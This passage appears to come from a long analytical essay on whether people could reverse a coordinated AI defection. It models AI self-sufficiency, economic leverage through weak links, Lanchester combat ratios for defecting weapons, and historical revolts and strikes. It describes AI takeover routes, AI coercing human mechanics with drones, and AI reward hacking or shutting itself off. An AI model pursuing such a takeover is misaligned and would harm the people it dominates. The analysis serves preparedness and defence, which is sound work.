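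People lose the ability to starve AI once it can produce enough without them to cover the wear and tear on its machines, in every sector it depends on. None of the three levels marks exactly that point. If AI needs only 2,000 tonnes of copper a year to keep its machines going, it has enough just past adequacy, when it would still lose 97.5 per cent of output without people, but if it needs 50,000 tonnes, it doesn't have enough even at parity.

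People may not notice when AI becomes able to keep itself running without them. Cotra points out that nobody would hand a sector over to machines that could only just run it. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. A government could find out by keeping people out of one mine or power station for a month, though it would have to accept the lost output.

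Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put the condition about wear and tear into a formula for humanoid robots that help to build more of their own kind. Their growth feeds on itself only if

(*r* / *δ*) e^(*Ka*) > 1,

where *r* is the number of new robots that each existing robot would help to produce in a year if robots were scarce, *δ* is the fraction that people or machines retire each year, *a* is the number of robots in billions, and *K* describes how each robot's productivity changes as the stock grows. Suppose *r* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.2 and *K* is 0.5. With few robots the left side is about 0.75, so the stock would shrink unless factories run by people topped it up. It reaches 1 at roughly 575 million robots. If *r* were 0.3, the robots could multiply from the start.

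The number of robots alone therefore doesn't show whether AI could keep itself running without people. Ten thousand robots might already be able to replace themselves, while a billion of a worse design might still depend on factories run by people. Zaccone and colleagues couldn't fit this part of their model because they had no data on robots building robots, so it gives a condition to check but no date for when AI might meet it.

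### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

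Lee first points to the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to lift something without crushing it. Robots can dance much more easily than they can pick things up. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. The best evidence for her view is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). People have used remote manipulators since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, AI with equally good judgement should be able to as well.

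Lee's second objection is about repair, and this evidence doesn't help with it. A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Keeping a million robots at work would take 100,000 replacements a year if each lasted ten years, and 52 million replacements or major repairs a year if each lasted a week. Robots could do the repairs, but many of them would then do little else.

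Lee and Cotra disagree less about scale than their forecasts suggest. Lee thinks getting from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots would take ten to twenty years. Cotra talks of millions of bodies. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would make about 10 million in total after ten years, 100 million after a little over thirteen and a billion after about seventeen. Even Lee's larger number would be reached within the twenty years that he thinks is too short. His doubt must therefore be mostly about when the doubling starts, because he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start.

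Lee has seen such delays before. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small delivery robots carried lunches along the pavement, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. Self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases about a decade ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

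Lee also questions whether AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists have never written down which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

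Cotra also allows for a route that needs few robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough AI would probably find a way to do this, but thinks it might take decades. They agree on several signs to watch, including the cost, number and durability of humanoid robots. Lee's doubts about repair seem well founded for today's robots, but a government planning for a joint defection can't rely on having fifty years when one informed forecaster expects ten.

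### One task in twenty

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Binder thinks these remaining tasks would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour.

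Binder is probably right about growth, but in a joint defection the one task in twenty that still needs people could matter more than the other nineteen. That remaining work would have little effect on production in peacetime, but it would limit production in a conflict. If every chip factory needs a technician to clear a blocked pump, the factory stops when the technicians go home, however much it produced the day before.

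Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would still need once robots do most of the work. This part of their debate bears most directly on reversal, because those people would have leverage. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. But Cotra can imagine a future in which millions of robots do nearly everything and only a few thousand people fill the gaps, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the gaps are scattered all over the world. For example, someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect the fibre, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams.

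Even Lee's number is small beside the world's population. If AI needed any 10 million people out of about 5 billion of working age, a strike would fail unless more than 99.8 per cent of them refused to work. If it needed 50,000 particular engineers, those engineers could stop it by themselves, provided the machines failed before AI had coached other people to do their work. Coaching through earpieces could make the replacements ready much sooner, which is why Cotra asks how much expertise the remaining people would need as well as how many there would be. Once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, she adds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

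### AI that borrows human hands

AI can organise physical work before robots are able to do it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do, advises each of them in real time and coordinates large projects from moment to moment. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

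Forethought estimates that this alone might raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and moving displaced office workers into manual work could double output again. Multiplying these factors gives a 9- to 12-fold increase. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that AI could bring ordinary workers and firms up to the level of the best, which often takes better equipment as well as better instructions.

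Early forms of this arrangement already exist. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggests that unskilled workers coached through construction jobs by phone could be a step toward a robot economy.

AI's share of physical work could be close to zero throughout this stage, since people would still do all the manual tasks and could stop doing them. But if AI had made all the plans for years, people might no longer know which tasks to do, or why. Their fallback would have to include human managers and planners as well as fitters.

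The second stage could remove people's leverage quickly. American manufacturing produces value each year equal to roughly half of its physical capital, which suggests that the capital could copy itself in about two years. Forethought adjusts this for better management by AI and estimates an initial doubling time on the order of a year. Binder's estimate is similar. He used the American government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast the system could grow if it reinvested its output and built its own workers. In his calculation, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

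*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months. Binder estimates six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. All these figures assume that robots work as well as people and keep working, which Lee doubts. They show how fast the change could go once his objections no longer apply, but not when that will be. Binder also expects a slower start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double, because the economy has few robots to begin with.

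If the number of robots AI has doubles every year, its physical share would give governments a late warning. Suppose AI needs 100 million robots to be self-sufficient. It would have 12.5 million three years before reaching that number and 50 million one year before, so a government that waited until AI had half the robots it needed would have a year left to use its leverage. Binder accepts that regulators could slow this growth, but he expects some country to allow it for the profits.

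### Extinction needs more than control does

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, but not whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Nuclear war seemed unlikely to kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, though the team couldn't rule out that a combination of diseases could cause extinction. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

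The team concluded that AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

If any of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Self-sufficiency is on the list because a plague would also kill the people who keep AI running, and AI would still have to find the survivors. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before it could find them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records a similar argument from optimists about AI risk, who think superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can sustain itself. If civilisation collapsed, they argue,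 the AI would die out and some people would survive.

AI's dependence on human workers is a strong argument that people would not go extinct, but a much weaker one that they would keep control. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that each need their own argument. AI that needed power station crews would have good reason to keep them fed, housed and at work, but its dependence on them would not give them any say.

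The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control by showing enough strength, long before it was able to kill everybody, or could hire people to do what it needed. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to become self-sufficient. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. But Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later, and after a worldwide defection there might be no outside army to do the same.

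Cotra agrees that AI might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who puts extinction ten to twenty years away but thinks people might irrecoverably lose control in only one to five years, through economic competition or psychological influence. If he is right, that loss of control could come years before the first data centre that runs without people.

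Needing people would still be a weakness, because AI would have to let them near its machines. A technician with access to a power station can refuse to mend a turbine or can break it, and a few saboteurs might do more than a large strike. AI could watch for this with the cameras it used to direct the work, but it would also need some way to punish or replace anyone who disobeyed. In Sudland, where AI can run 45 per cent of the machines without people, it would need mechanics for many of the rest, and it has the drones to force them to work. Most of them might work without being forced if their families depended on food from ports that AI controlled, but they could hide their tools and wait for the turbines to fail if their towns had six months of food and fuel in stores that people ran by hand.

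## What economic and military models say about shares and leverage

If the mechanics who keep power stations running quit, they could hurt AI far more than their share of the workforce suggests. AI might have the same kind of leverage over people if it did a small amount of work that nobody else could do. Simple economic and military models show how far a group's leverage can differ from its share of the work or weapons.

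### How a small sector can stop everything

Economists have a good reason to treat a sector's share of sales as a measure of its importance. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy a small change in one sector's productivity affects total output as follows:

% change in total output = *λ* × % change in the sector's productivity,

where *λ* is the sector's sales divided by GDP. If electricity sales equal 4 per cent of GDP and power stations become 1 per cent less productive, total output falls by 0.04 per cent. One doesn't need to know who buys the electricity or what they could use instead, because the price already reflects what a little more of it is worth to them. If the theorem also held for large changes, AI's work share would show what people would lose by shutting it down.

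Hulten's theorem, which measures an industry's importance by its sales as a share of GDP, holds only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate this with Walmart and electricity. Each has sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP, so the theorem treats them as equally important. But if most Walmarts closed, their customers could shop elsewhere, whereas very little else would work without most power stations. As electricity runs short, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so the next loss does more harm.

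According to *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025), oil sales rose from 2 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 per cent in 1980, so a shock of the same size would have done almost four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for this rising share, their estimate of the world output lost to the oil shocks rose from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent.

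How quickly the damage grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, written *θ*, which measures how easily users can replace one thing with another. It is zero for left and right shoes and very high for two brands of flour. In the simplest case that Baqaee and Farhi consider, workers can't move between sectors. If one sector's output falls to a fraction *x* of normal and everything else stays the same, total output as a fraction of normal is

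*Y* = [(1 − *ω*) + *ω* *x*^((*θ* − 1)/*θ*)]^(*θ*/(*θ* − 1)),

where *ω* is the sector's share before the shock. Take a sector with a 4 per cent share that falls to a tenth of its output. With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so

*Y* = 1 / (0.96 + 0.04/0.1) = 1 / 1.36 ≈ 0.74,

and the country loses about 26 per cent of its output. With an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes *Y* = *x*^*ω*, which gives 0.1^0.04 ≈ 0.91, a loss of about 9 per cent. Here is the fall in total output for other losses in the same sector:

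| Output the sector keeps | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 80% | 17% | 7% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

Hulten's theorem works well in the top row, where the elasticity makes no visible difference. In the bottom row, a sector that makes up 4 per cent of the economy can halt all output. Total output also falls to zero when the elasticity is 1, but so slowly that 58 per cent would remain if the sector still produced a millionth of its usual output.

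A sector ten times as large, with a 40 per cent share, might make products that people can replace fairly easily. With an elasticity of 2, losing the whole sector leaves (0.6)², or 36 per cent, of normal output. That would be a catastrophe, but losing the small sector with an elasticity of 0.5 would stop all of the country's production. A 4 per cent share of work can therefore give AI more leverage than a 40 per cent share.

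One shouldn't take the zero literally, because people can grow some food without electricity and have stocks to use up. The elasticity also rises with time. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found elasticities well below 1 over short periods, sometimes close to zero, but people find more substitutes over years. If workers could move freely into the damaged sector, the 26 per cent loss would shrink to about 15 per cent. A country whose AI has defected can move workers this way only if it has fallback, meaning people who know the work and equipment they can use.

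Substitution is usually much easier between firms in one sector than between whole sectors. A hospital that loses one AI supplier can turn to another, so the loss may do little harm. But in a joint defection, the other suppliers' systems may have defected too. The relevant elasticity is then the low one between AI's work and everything else, and a country that has coped well with losing single suppliers might do much worse. Even one supplier can be hard to replace, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty security update grounded flights.

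Debt is another reason shares can mislead. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) examines an economy where every elasticity is 1, so Hulten's theorem should hold exactly. The theorem fails if firms borrow at a cost and have only partial information about the shocks, and the harm can then be larger than a sector's sales suggest.

### Weak links

A task is a weak link if its scarcity holds back everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an American economy in which every task is a weak link. If all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of the remaining task. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If that figure also applied to the 4 per cent sector above, cutting the sector's output to a tenth would reduce the country's total output by 62 per cent instead of 26.

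Computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. The share fell because the price of computing dropped faster than firms found uses for it. Few of those firms could do without computers today. AI's share of work, measured in money, could fall in the same way while people came to depend on it more.

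Because of weak links, people also keep leverage over AI through the tasks it can't yet do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, because the tasks that people still do limit output. But this leverage lasts only while those tasks remain hard to automate, and firms have a strong incentive to automate the ones that limit their output most.

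Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. Software, for example, is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite free software would raise output by only 2 per cent, but losing all software would reduce output to zero.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. If a country did this and then had to switch the AI off, the loss would depend on whether people could return to their old jobs. If they could do so immediately, output would fall by 16 per cent, back to where it started. If they had forgotten how, half of the country's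 inputs would be missing, and with weak links production would stop. AI's share of work is the same in both cases, but Cotra's test of removing AI and seeing how far output falls would distinguish them.

### Why a weapon that changes sides counts twice

Lost work can be replaced, at least in principle, but a weapon that defects also starts shooting at its former owners. The standard way to model such a fight comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it in 1916. Suppose people have *H* weapons and AI has *M*. Each human weapon destroys *h* enemy weapons a day and each AI weapon destroys *m*, so

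d*H*/d*t* = −*mM* and d*M*/d*t* = −*hH*.

To see who wins, look at how the quantity *hH*² − *mM*² changes over time:

2*hH*(−*mM*) − 2*mM*(−*hH*) = 0.

Under the square law, each side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers matter so much because a larger force does more of the shooting and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. The human side's strength minus the AI side's stays constant as both take losses. If this difference starts positive, the human force *H* can't reach zero before the AI force *M* does, and people win; if it starts negative, AI wins.

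MacKay (2005) gives the example in *Lanchester combat models* of a force with twice as many units as its enemy, each a third as effective. The larger force is stronger by a ratio of 4 to 3, and it wins with half of its units surviving.

Suppose a government with 100 drones faces an enemy with 50 equally good ones. If 20 of the government's drones crash, it has 80 against 50, a lead of 30. If the 20 join the enemy instead, it has 80 against 70, a lead of 10. Each drone that changes sides reduces the lead by two. Under the square law, the government's advantage in strength is 2.6 to 1 after the crashes but only 1.3 to 1 after the defections.

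We can now work out how large AI's coercive share has to be for an even fight. Let *s* be that share and let *q* = *m*/*h* be the relative effectiveness of the defecting weapons. People's strength is proportional to (1 − *s*)² and AI's to *qs*². These are equal when 1 − *s* = *s*√*q*, which gives

*s* = 1 / (1 + √*q*).

If the defecting weapons are no better than the others, AI needs half of all the weapons to break even. If they are four times as effective, perhaps because they react faster and coordinate better, it needs a third, and if they are nine times as effective, it needs a quarter. Sudland's AI, with 40 per cent of the country's force, would break even if its weapons were 2.25 times as effective as those of the people fighting it. Norland's AI, with 2 per cent, would need weapons 2,401 times as effective.

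People can win a fight below the threshold and still suffer ruinous losses. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) gives a formula for how many weapons the winner keeps. If AI has 30 of 100 weapons, each four times as effective as a human one, people win, but they have only √(70² − 4 × 30²) ≈ 36 of their 70 weapons left to hold the country afterward.

The square law also affects how to count weapons. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength is the average effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If a force has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, and each tank is worth 30 soldiers, the number to square is 1,020. Counting each tank as 30 soldiers and squaring the total, 1,600, would overstate the force's strength by 57 per cent. A coercive share that gives extra weight to powerful weapons may be a sensible summary of an arsenal, but it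 isn't the *s* in this formula.

### What the square law leaves out

MacKay reports that the law fits data from battles such as Kursk rather poorly, partly because armies seldom fight in one continuous mass. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of victory in two sets of historical battles. The break-even share is therefore more useful for showing what makes a defection dangerous than for predicting who would win.

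Several of the missing factors could make things worse for people. The law assumes that every unit can fight at once, that nobody wastes fire on targets already destroyed, and that both sides fight to the last unit. *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) relaxes all three assumptions. At Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, 6 Syrian tanks beat 30 Israeli tanks because the terrain forced the Israelis into a single column. An army that can't tell which targets it has already destroyed needs to be twice as effective to compensate. If people had this handicap and AI didn't, the break-even share at *q* = 4 would fall from 33 to 26 per cent. If people could also deploy only a third of their weapons at first, and would give up after losing three quarters of them, the share would fall to 20 per cent.

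People may not fight as one army either. An army split into four equal parts, which an enemy can fight one after another, has only a quarter of its combined strength. With four governments fighting separately, the break-even share at *q* = 4 would again be 20 per cent. This supports Christiano's expectation that AI could win well before it could beat a united humanity. Division would weaken AI in the same way if its weapons belonged to separate systems that didn't help each other.

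Popular support, which Lanchester's law ignores, should favour people. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models a war in which both sides depend on the population for recruits, information and supplies. The initial sizes of the two forces don't affect who wins. A side wins if the ratio of its supporters to its opponents in the population is greater than the enemy's fighting advantage on the enemy's own ground. For example, a side with 80 per cent support wins unless that advantage is more than 4 to 1.

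Almost everyone might oppose an AI that had openly defected, but their opposition would help only while the AI needed people for recruits or supplies. Loyalties could also change. When people in the model drift towards whichever side controls more of the country, stalemates become unstable and one side ends up with everyone's support. Early victories might then win the AI the human helpers it lacked.

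AI's weapons may also depend on human crews. In one version of MacKay's model, a fighting unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units behind it. Suppose AI's drones are four times as effective as people's weapons but rely on human ground crews, and four fifths of the crews walk out. The drones' relative effectiveness falls from 4 to 0.8, and the break-even share rises from 33 to 53 per cent. A drone force large enough to win with full crews could therefore be too small after the walkout. The effect depends on whether robots can do the crews' work, which is part of the physical share.

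### Access, endurance and denial

To reverse a joint defection, people have to reach the machines, stay alive and stop AI from rebuilding. One can combine the economic and military models by turning these jobs into three conditions, each a ratio that has to be greater than 1:

- **Access:** people's fighting strength divided by AI's.
- **Endurance:** the stocks of food, fuel, medicine and parts that people have, divided by the stocks they need until they can live without AI.
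- **Denial:** the rate at which AI loses equipment divided by the rate at which it replaces it.

If any one of these fails, the reversal fails, so it requires

min(access, endurance, denial) > 1.

As with the inputs to a data centre, a surplus in one ratio can't make up for a shortage in another.

The stocks people need depend on how fast production recovers. Suppose that without AI, people can at first produce a fraction *f* of the essentials they normally consume, and that this fraction rises at a steady rate to 1 over *T* weeks. The stocks have to cover the shortfall, which averages half its initial size, so people need enough for (1 − *f*)*T*/2 weeks of normal consumption. If production starts at 40 per cent of consumption and takes 40 weeks to recover, they need 12 weeks of stocks.

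The table below applies this to three imagined worlds, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The ratios depend on more than the shares, and every other number is an assumption. In all three worlds, people have six weeks of stocks, recovery takes 40 weeks, and AI's weapons are as good as people's.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work share | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Physical share | 5% | 5% | 60% |
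| Coercive share | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Essentials people can produce at once | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Equipment AI loses / replaces each month | 20% / 1% | 4% / 1% | 5% / 10% |
| Access ratio | no armed resistance | 0.44 | 81 |
| Endurance ratio | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Denial ratio | 20 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Condition that fails first | endurance | access | denial |

In World A, people can walk into the data centres, and AI has few machines for repairs. But people run out of essentials, because the scenario assumes that AI's 60 per cent of the work includes planning for food, power and medicine, which nobody has practised doing without AI. If the 60 per cent were mostly advertising and entertainment, people might produce 90 per cent of their essentials from the start. They would then need only two weeks of stocks, and all three conditions would hold.

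In World B, people can feed themselves but are militarily weaker than AI, with (40/60)², or 0.44, of its strength. They might still win by waiting, because the table assumes that AI's equipment, including its weapons, wears out faster than AI can replace it, at a net loss of 3 per cent a month. After a little over 13 months, AI would have no more working weapons than people do, provided people had kept theirs in repair. Waiting fails if AI can force human mechanics to work for it, or uses its weapons to seize the farms.

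World C is the hardest to judge from its coercive share. People are 81 times as strong as AI in a fight and have just enough stocks, so they could win every battle. But AI is assumed to control every step in making new machines, at sites scattered over a wide area. It replaces twice what it loses, so its stock of equipment doubles in about 14 months. If it lacked just one part that only people could make, it would replace nothing and lose half its equipment in about the same time. AI's physical share might hardly differ between the two cases.

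Only the coercive share enters one of the ratios directly, so it is a better guide to access than the other two shares are to their conditions. The work share affects endurance only through the essentials that people can't produce without AI. The physical share affects denial only through AI's ability to make everything it needs. A government that knew only its three shares could make a rough guess about access, but it would have little idea whether it could meet the endurance and denial conditions.

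### If AI simply stops working

Endurance can fail even without an enemy. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a world in which AI does every economically valuable task better than people and makes the important decisions. In one of their scenarios, this AI stops working. It might modify itself to get unlimited reward without doing anything useful, or it might expect the future to be bad by its own standards and switch itself off.

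In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, people would have to rebuild with their own labour if AI stopped. By then, AI would have replaced human-designed machines with robot factories and specialised computers that nobody could run or repair without it, and people would no longer understand the technology. They think humanity might fall back to a primitive state amid violent conflict, and that the state of the world when AI stopped would determine whether this threatened humanity's existence. They describe the scenario in words and don't calculate how likely recovery would be.

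In this scenario nobody defends the data centres and nothing rebuilds them, so people could reach them and keep them shut down. AI's coercive share would make no difference, even at 100 per cent. Reversal would depend on whether people can feed themselves and keep warm while they relearn how to run a country.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people into this dependence. They also expect a takeover to be irreversible, because AI's abilities grow much faster than people's. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI that has stopped working.

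The formula for stocks implies that people would need roughly two and a half years of stocks if they could produce none of their essentials at first and took five years to recover. If they had kept enough farms, wells and workshops in human hands to produce 70 per cent of their essentials from the first day, they would need about nine months of stocks for the same five-year recovery.

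## What strikes, slave revolts and conquests show

Nobody has ever had to reverse a joint AI defection, but in many past conflicts one side did most of the work and the other had most of the weapons. AI could be on either side of such a conflict. If it did most of a country's work but controlled no weapons, it would be like a workforce facing an armed government. If it had the weapons but still needed people to repair its turbines, those people would be the workforce. This comparison is only about power, not about who is in the right.

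### Most of the work and few of the weapons

In the plantation colonies of the Caribbean, enslaved people did nearly all the work and had almost no weapons. France's largest colony there was Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (Popkin, 2014) puts its population in 1789 at 480,000 enslaved people, 30,000 whites and 28,000 free people of colour, mostly of mixed race. Enslaved people were 89 per cent of the population. The colony produced half of Europe's sugar and coffee. Free people of colour owned about a third of the slaves and made up most of the militia that kept the enslaved population under control.

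Refusing to work gave enslaved people little leverage. An owner lost money when they stopped cutting cane, but he could respond the same day with whips and guns. At Christmas 1831, for example, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, organised a refusal to work after the holiday unless owners paid wages. As many as 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people joined in. Some of them burned estates, and the strike became a revolt. Troops and militia crushed it in less than two weeks, killing about 200 people, and courts executed more than 300 afterwards. The rebels had killed 14 white people. In August 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, partly because the revolt had shown the danger of keeping it.

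Most other revolts failed just as quickly, without the same aftermath. Virginia's militia put down Nat Turner's revolt of August 1831 in about two days. According to Popkin, no slave revolt in the United States succeeded.

Some enslaved people won partial freedom by escaping. *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires* (McNeill, 1999) describes the communities that escapees built in the forest in Surinam. By 1772 these communities were strong enough to threaten the plantations, and the Dutch government sent 1,600 soldiers against them. The soldiers drove the escapees deeper into the forest, but only about 200 soldiers lived to return to Europe.

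McNeill also points out that Europeans were afraid to arm the enslaved majority, so they fought their Caribbean wars with troops from overseas. In Saint-Domingue that policy held for most of a century. A government that gave AI most of its work but kept weapons away from it would be following a similar policy.

### How Saint-Domingue's revolt succeeded

On the night of 22 August 1791, enslaved people across the north of Saint-Domingue rose together, killed their owners and burned plantations. The whites held the main cities. The rebel leaders at first asked for freedom only for themselves and their families and, for everyone else, three days a week to work on their own account. They did not yet demand an end to slavery, but the whites refused any concession. By autumn 1792 French troops had retaken most of the colony, so after a year this revolt was losing too.

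The situation changed because the rebels' opponents split. The French Revolution had turned the colony's whites against one another, and most of them refused to obey Sonthonax and Polverel, the two commissioners Paris had sent to take charge. In June 1793 a white faction tried to seize the main city, Cap Français. The commissioners were outnumbered, so they promised freedom to any rebels who would fight for them, and with that help they won. By October they had freed every slave in the colony, and France confirmed the decision in February 1794.

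Britain and Spain sent armies, and most of the black generals sided with one or the other. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had built the most effective army on the island, joined the French in May 1794. The French soon gained the advantage, and the British left in 1798.

The rebels already did nearly all of the work, so their share of it could hardly have risen. But their share of the fighting force went from almost nothing to the largest on the island within about three years, partly because European governments competed for their support. Similarly, a government that kept its drones under human control in peacetime might hand them over to AI if it were losing a war.

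Popkin attributes the rebels' success partly to numbers, since the enslaved outnumbered the whites by more than ten to one. But he also says that the whites' superior weapons had kept them in control despite those numbers, until they fell out with one another and with the free people of colour.

Military experience may also have helped. About half of the enslaved had been born in Africa, and some had been soldiers there. The historian John Thornton has argued that this experience was important, and in *Kongomania and the Numbers Game* he defends his argument, which is based on the armies of Kongo and Dahomey. David Geggus replies in *Response to Thornton, Mobley, and Sweet* that the proportion who had fought in wars "appears to be unknowable", because African armies also captured farmers, craftsmen and porters.

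Disease killed far more British soldiers in Saint-Domingue than combat did. Using British regimental returns, Geggus (1979) found in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s* that about 12,700 of the 20,200 soldiers Britain sent there died within five years, about 95 per cent of them from disease. McNeill's article puts British losses there at about 50,000, more than twice the number of soldiers Geggus found Britain had sent. McNeill's later lecture, *Mosquito Revolutions* (2013), gives 15,000 dead out of 23,000, which is much closer to Geggus's figures.

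But yellow fever had been in the colony long before the revolt without freeing anybody. People who survive it once are immune, and most people who grew up in the Caribbean had survived it as children. According to Geggus, the peacetime French garrison lost only about 6 per cent of its men a year, and by 1786 under 3 per cent. During the British occupation the rate was usually between 50 and 75 per cent. The difference arose mainly because European governments crowded thousands of newcomers into port towns, which they did only to fight a war. Disease therefore helped the rebels once they were strong enough to make Europe send whole armies against them.

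Toussaint seems to have counted on the rainy season. In an 1802 letter that McNeill quotes, Toussaint told one of his generals that they were waiting for it to rid them of their enemies. Napoleon had sent an army under General Leclerc to retake the colony that year, and the campaign began well for the French. They occupied the main ports, Toussaint's leading generals changed sides, and the French arrested Toussaint, who died in a French prison in 1803.

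But much of the population kept fighting without him. By autumn 1802 it was clear that France meant to restore slavery, as it had just done in Guadeloupe, and the generals changed sides again. Geggus reports that Leclerc's expedition lost almost 25,000 of its 35,000 men in nine months. War between Britain and France resumed in May 1803 and cut the French off from supplies. They surrendered at the end of the year, and Haiti became independent on 1 January 1804, a little over twelve years after the revolt began.

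Toussaint also needed people to work, because his army depended on income from the plantations. He sent most former slaves back to the plantations, with pay but without permission to leave. AI that still needed human mechanics might treat them the same way.

### Three strikes against governments

Strikes show more directly how much leverage work gives people, because strikers usually don't try to win by fighting. Three twentieth-century strikes ended very differently.

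On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade of about 5,000 men, which the German government had ordered to disband, marched into Berlin and installed a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Senior army commanders refused to fight the brigade, and the elected ministers fled. Trade unions and Social Democrats called a general strike, and about 12 million workers joined it. Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. Kapp resigned on 17 March.

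The Kapp Putsch is the best historical evidence that people can defeat an armed takeover by refusing to work for it. But the army had not fully backed Kapp. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, workers formed an armed force of about 50,000 during the strike. The army had been unwilling to fire on Kapp's soldiers, but it attacked the Ruhr workers in early April and, with volunteer units, killed more than 1,000 people.

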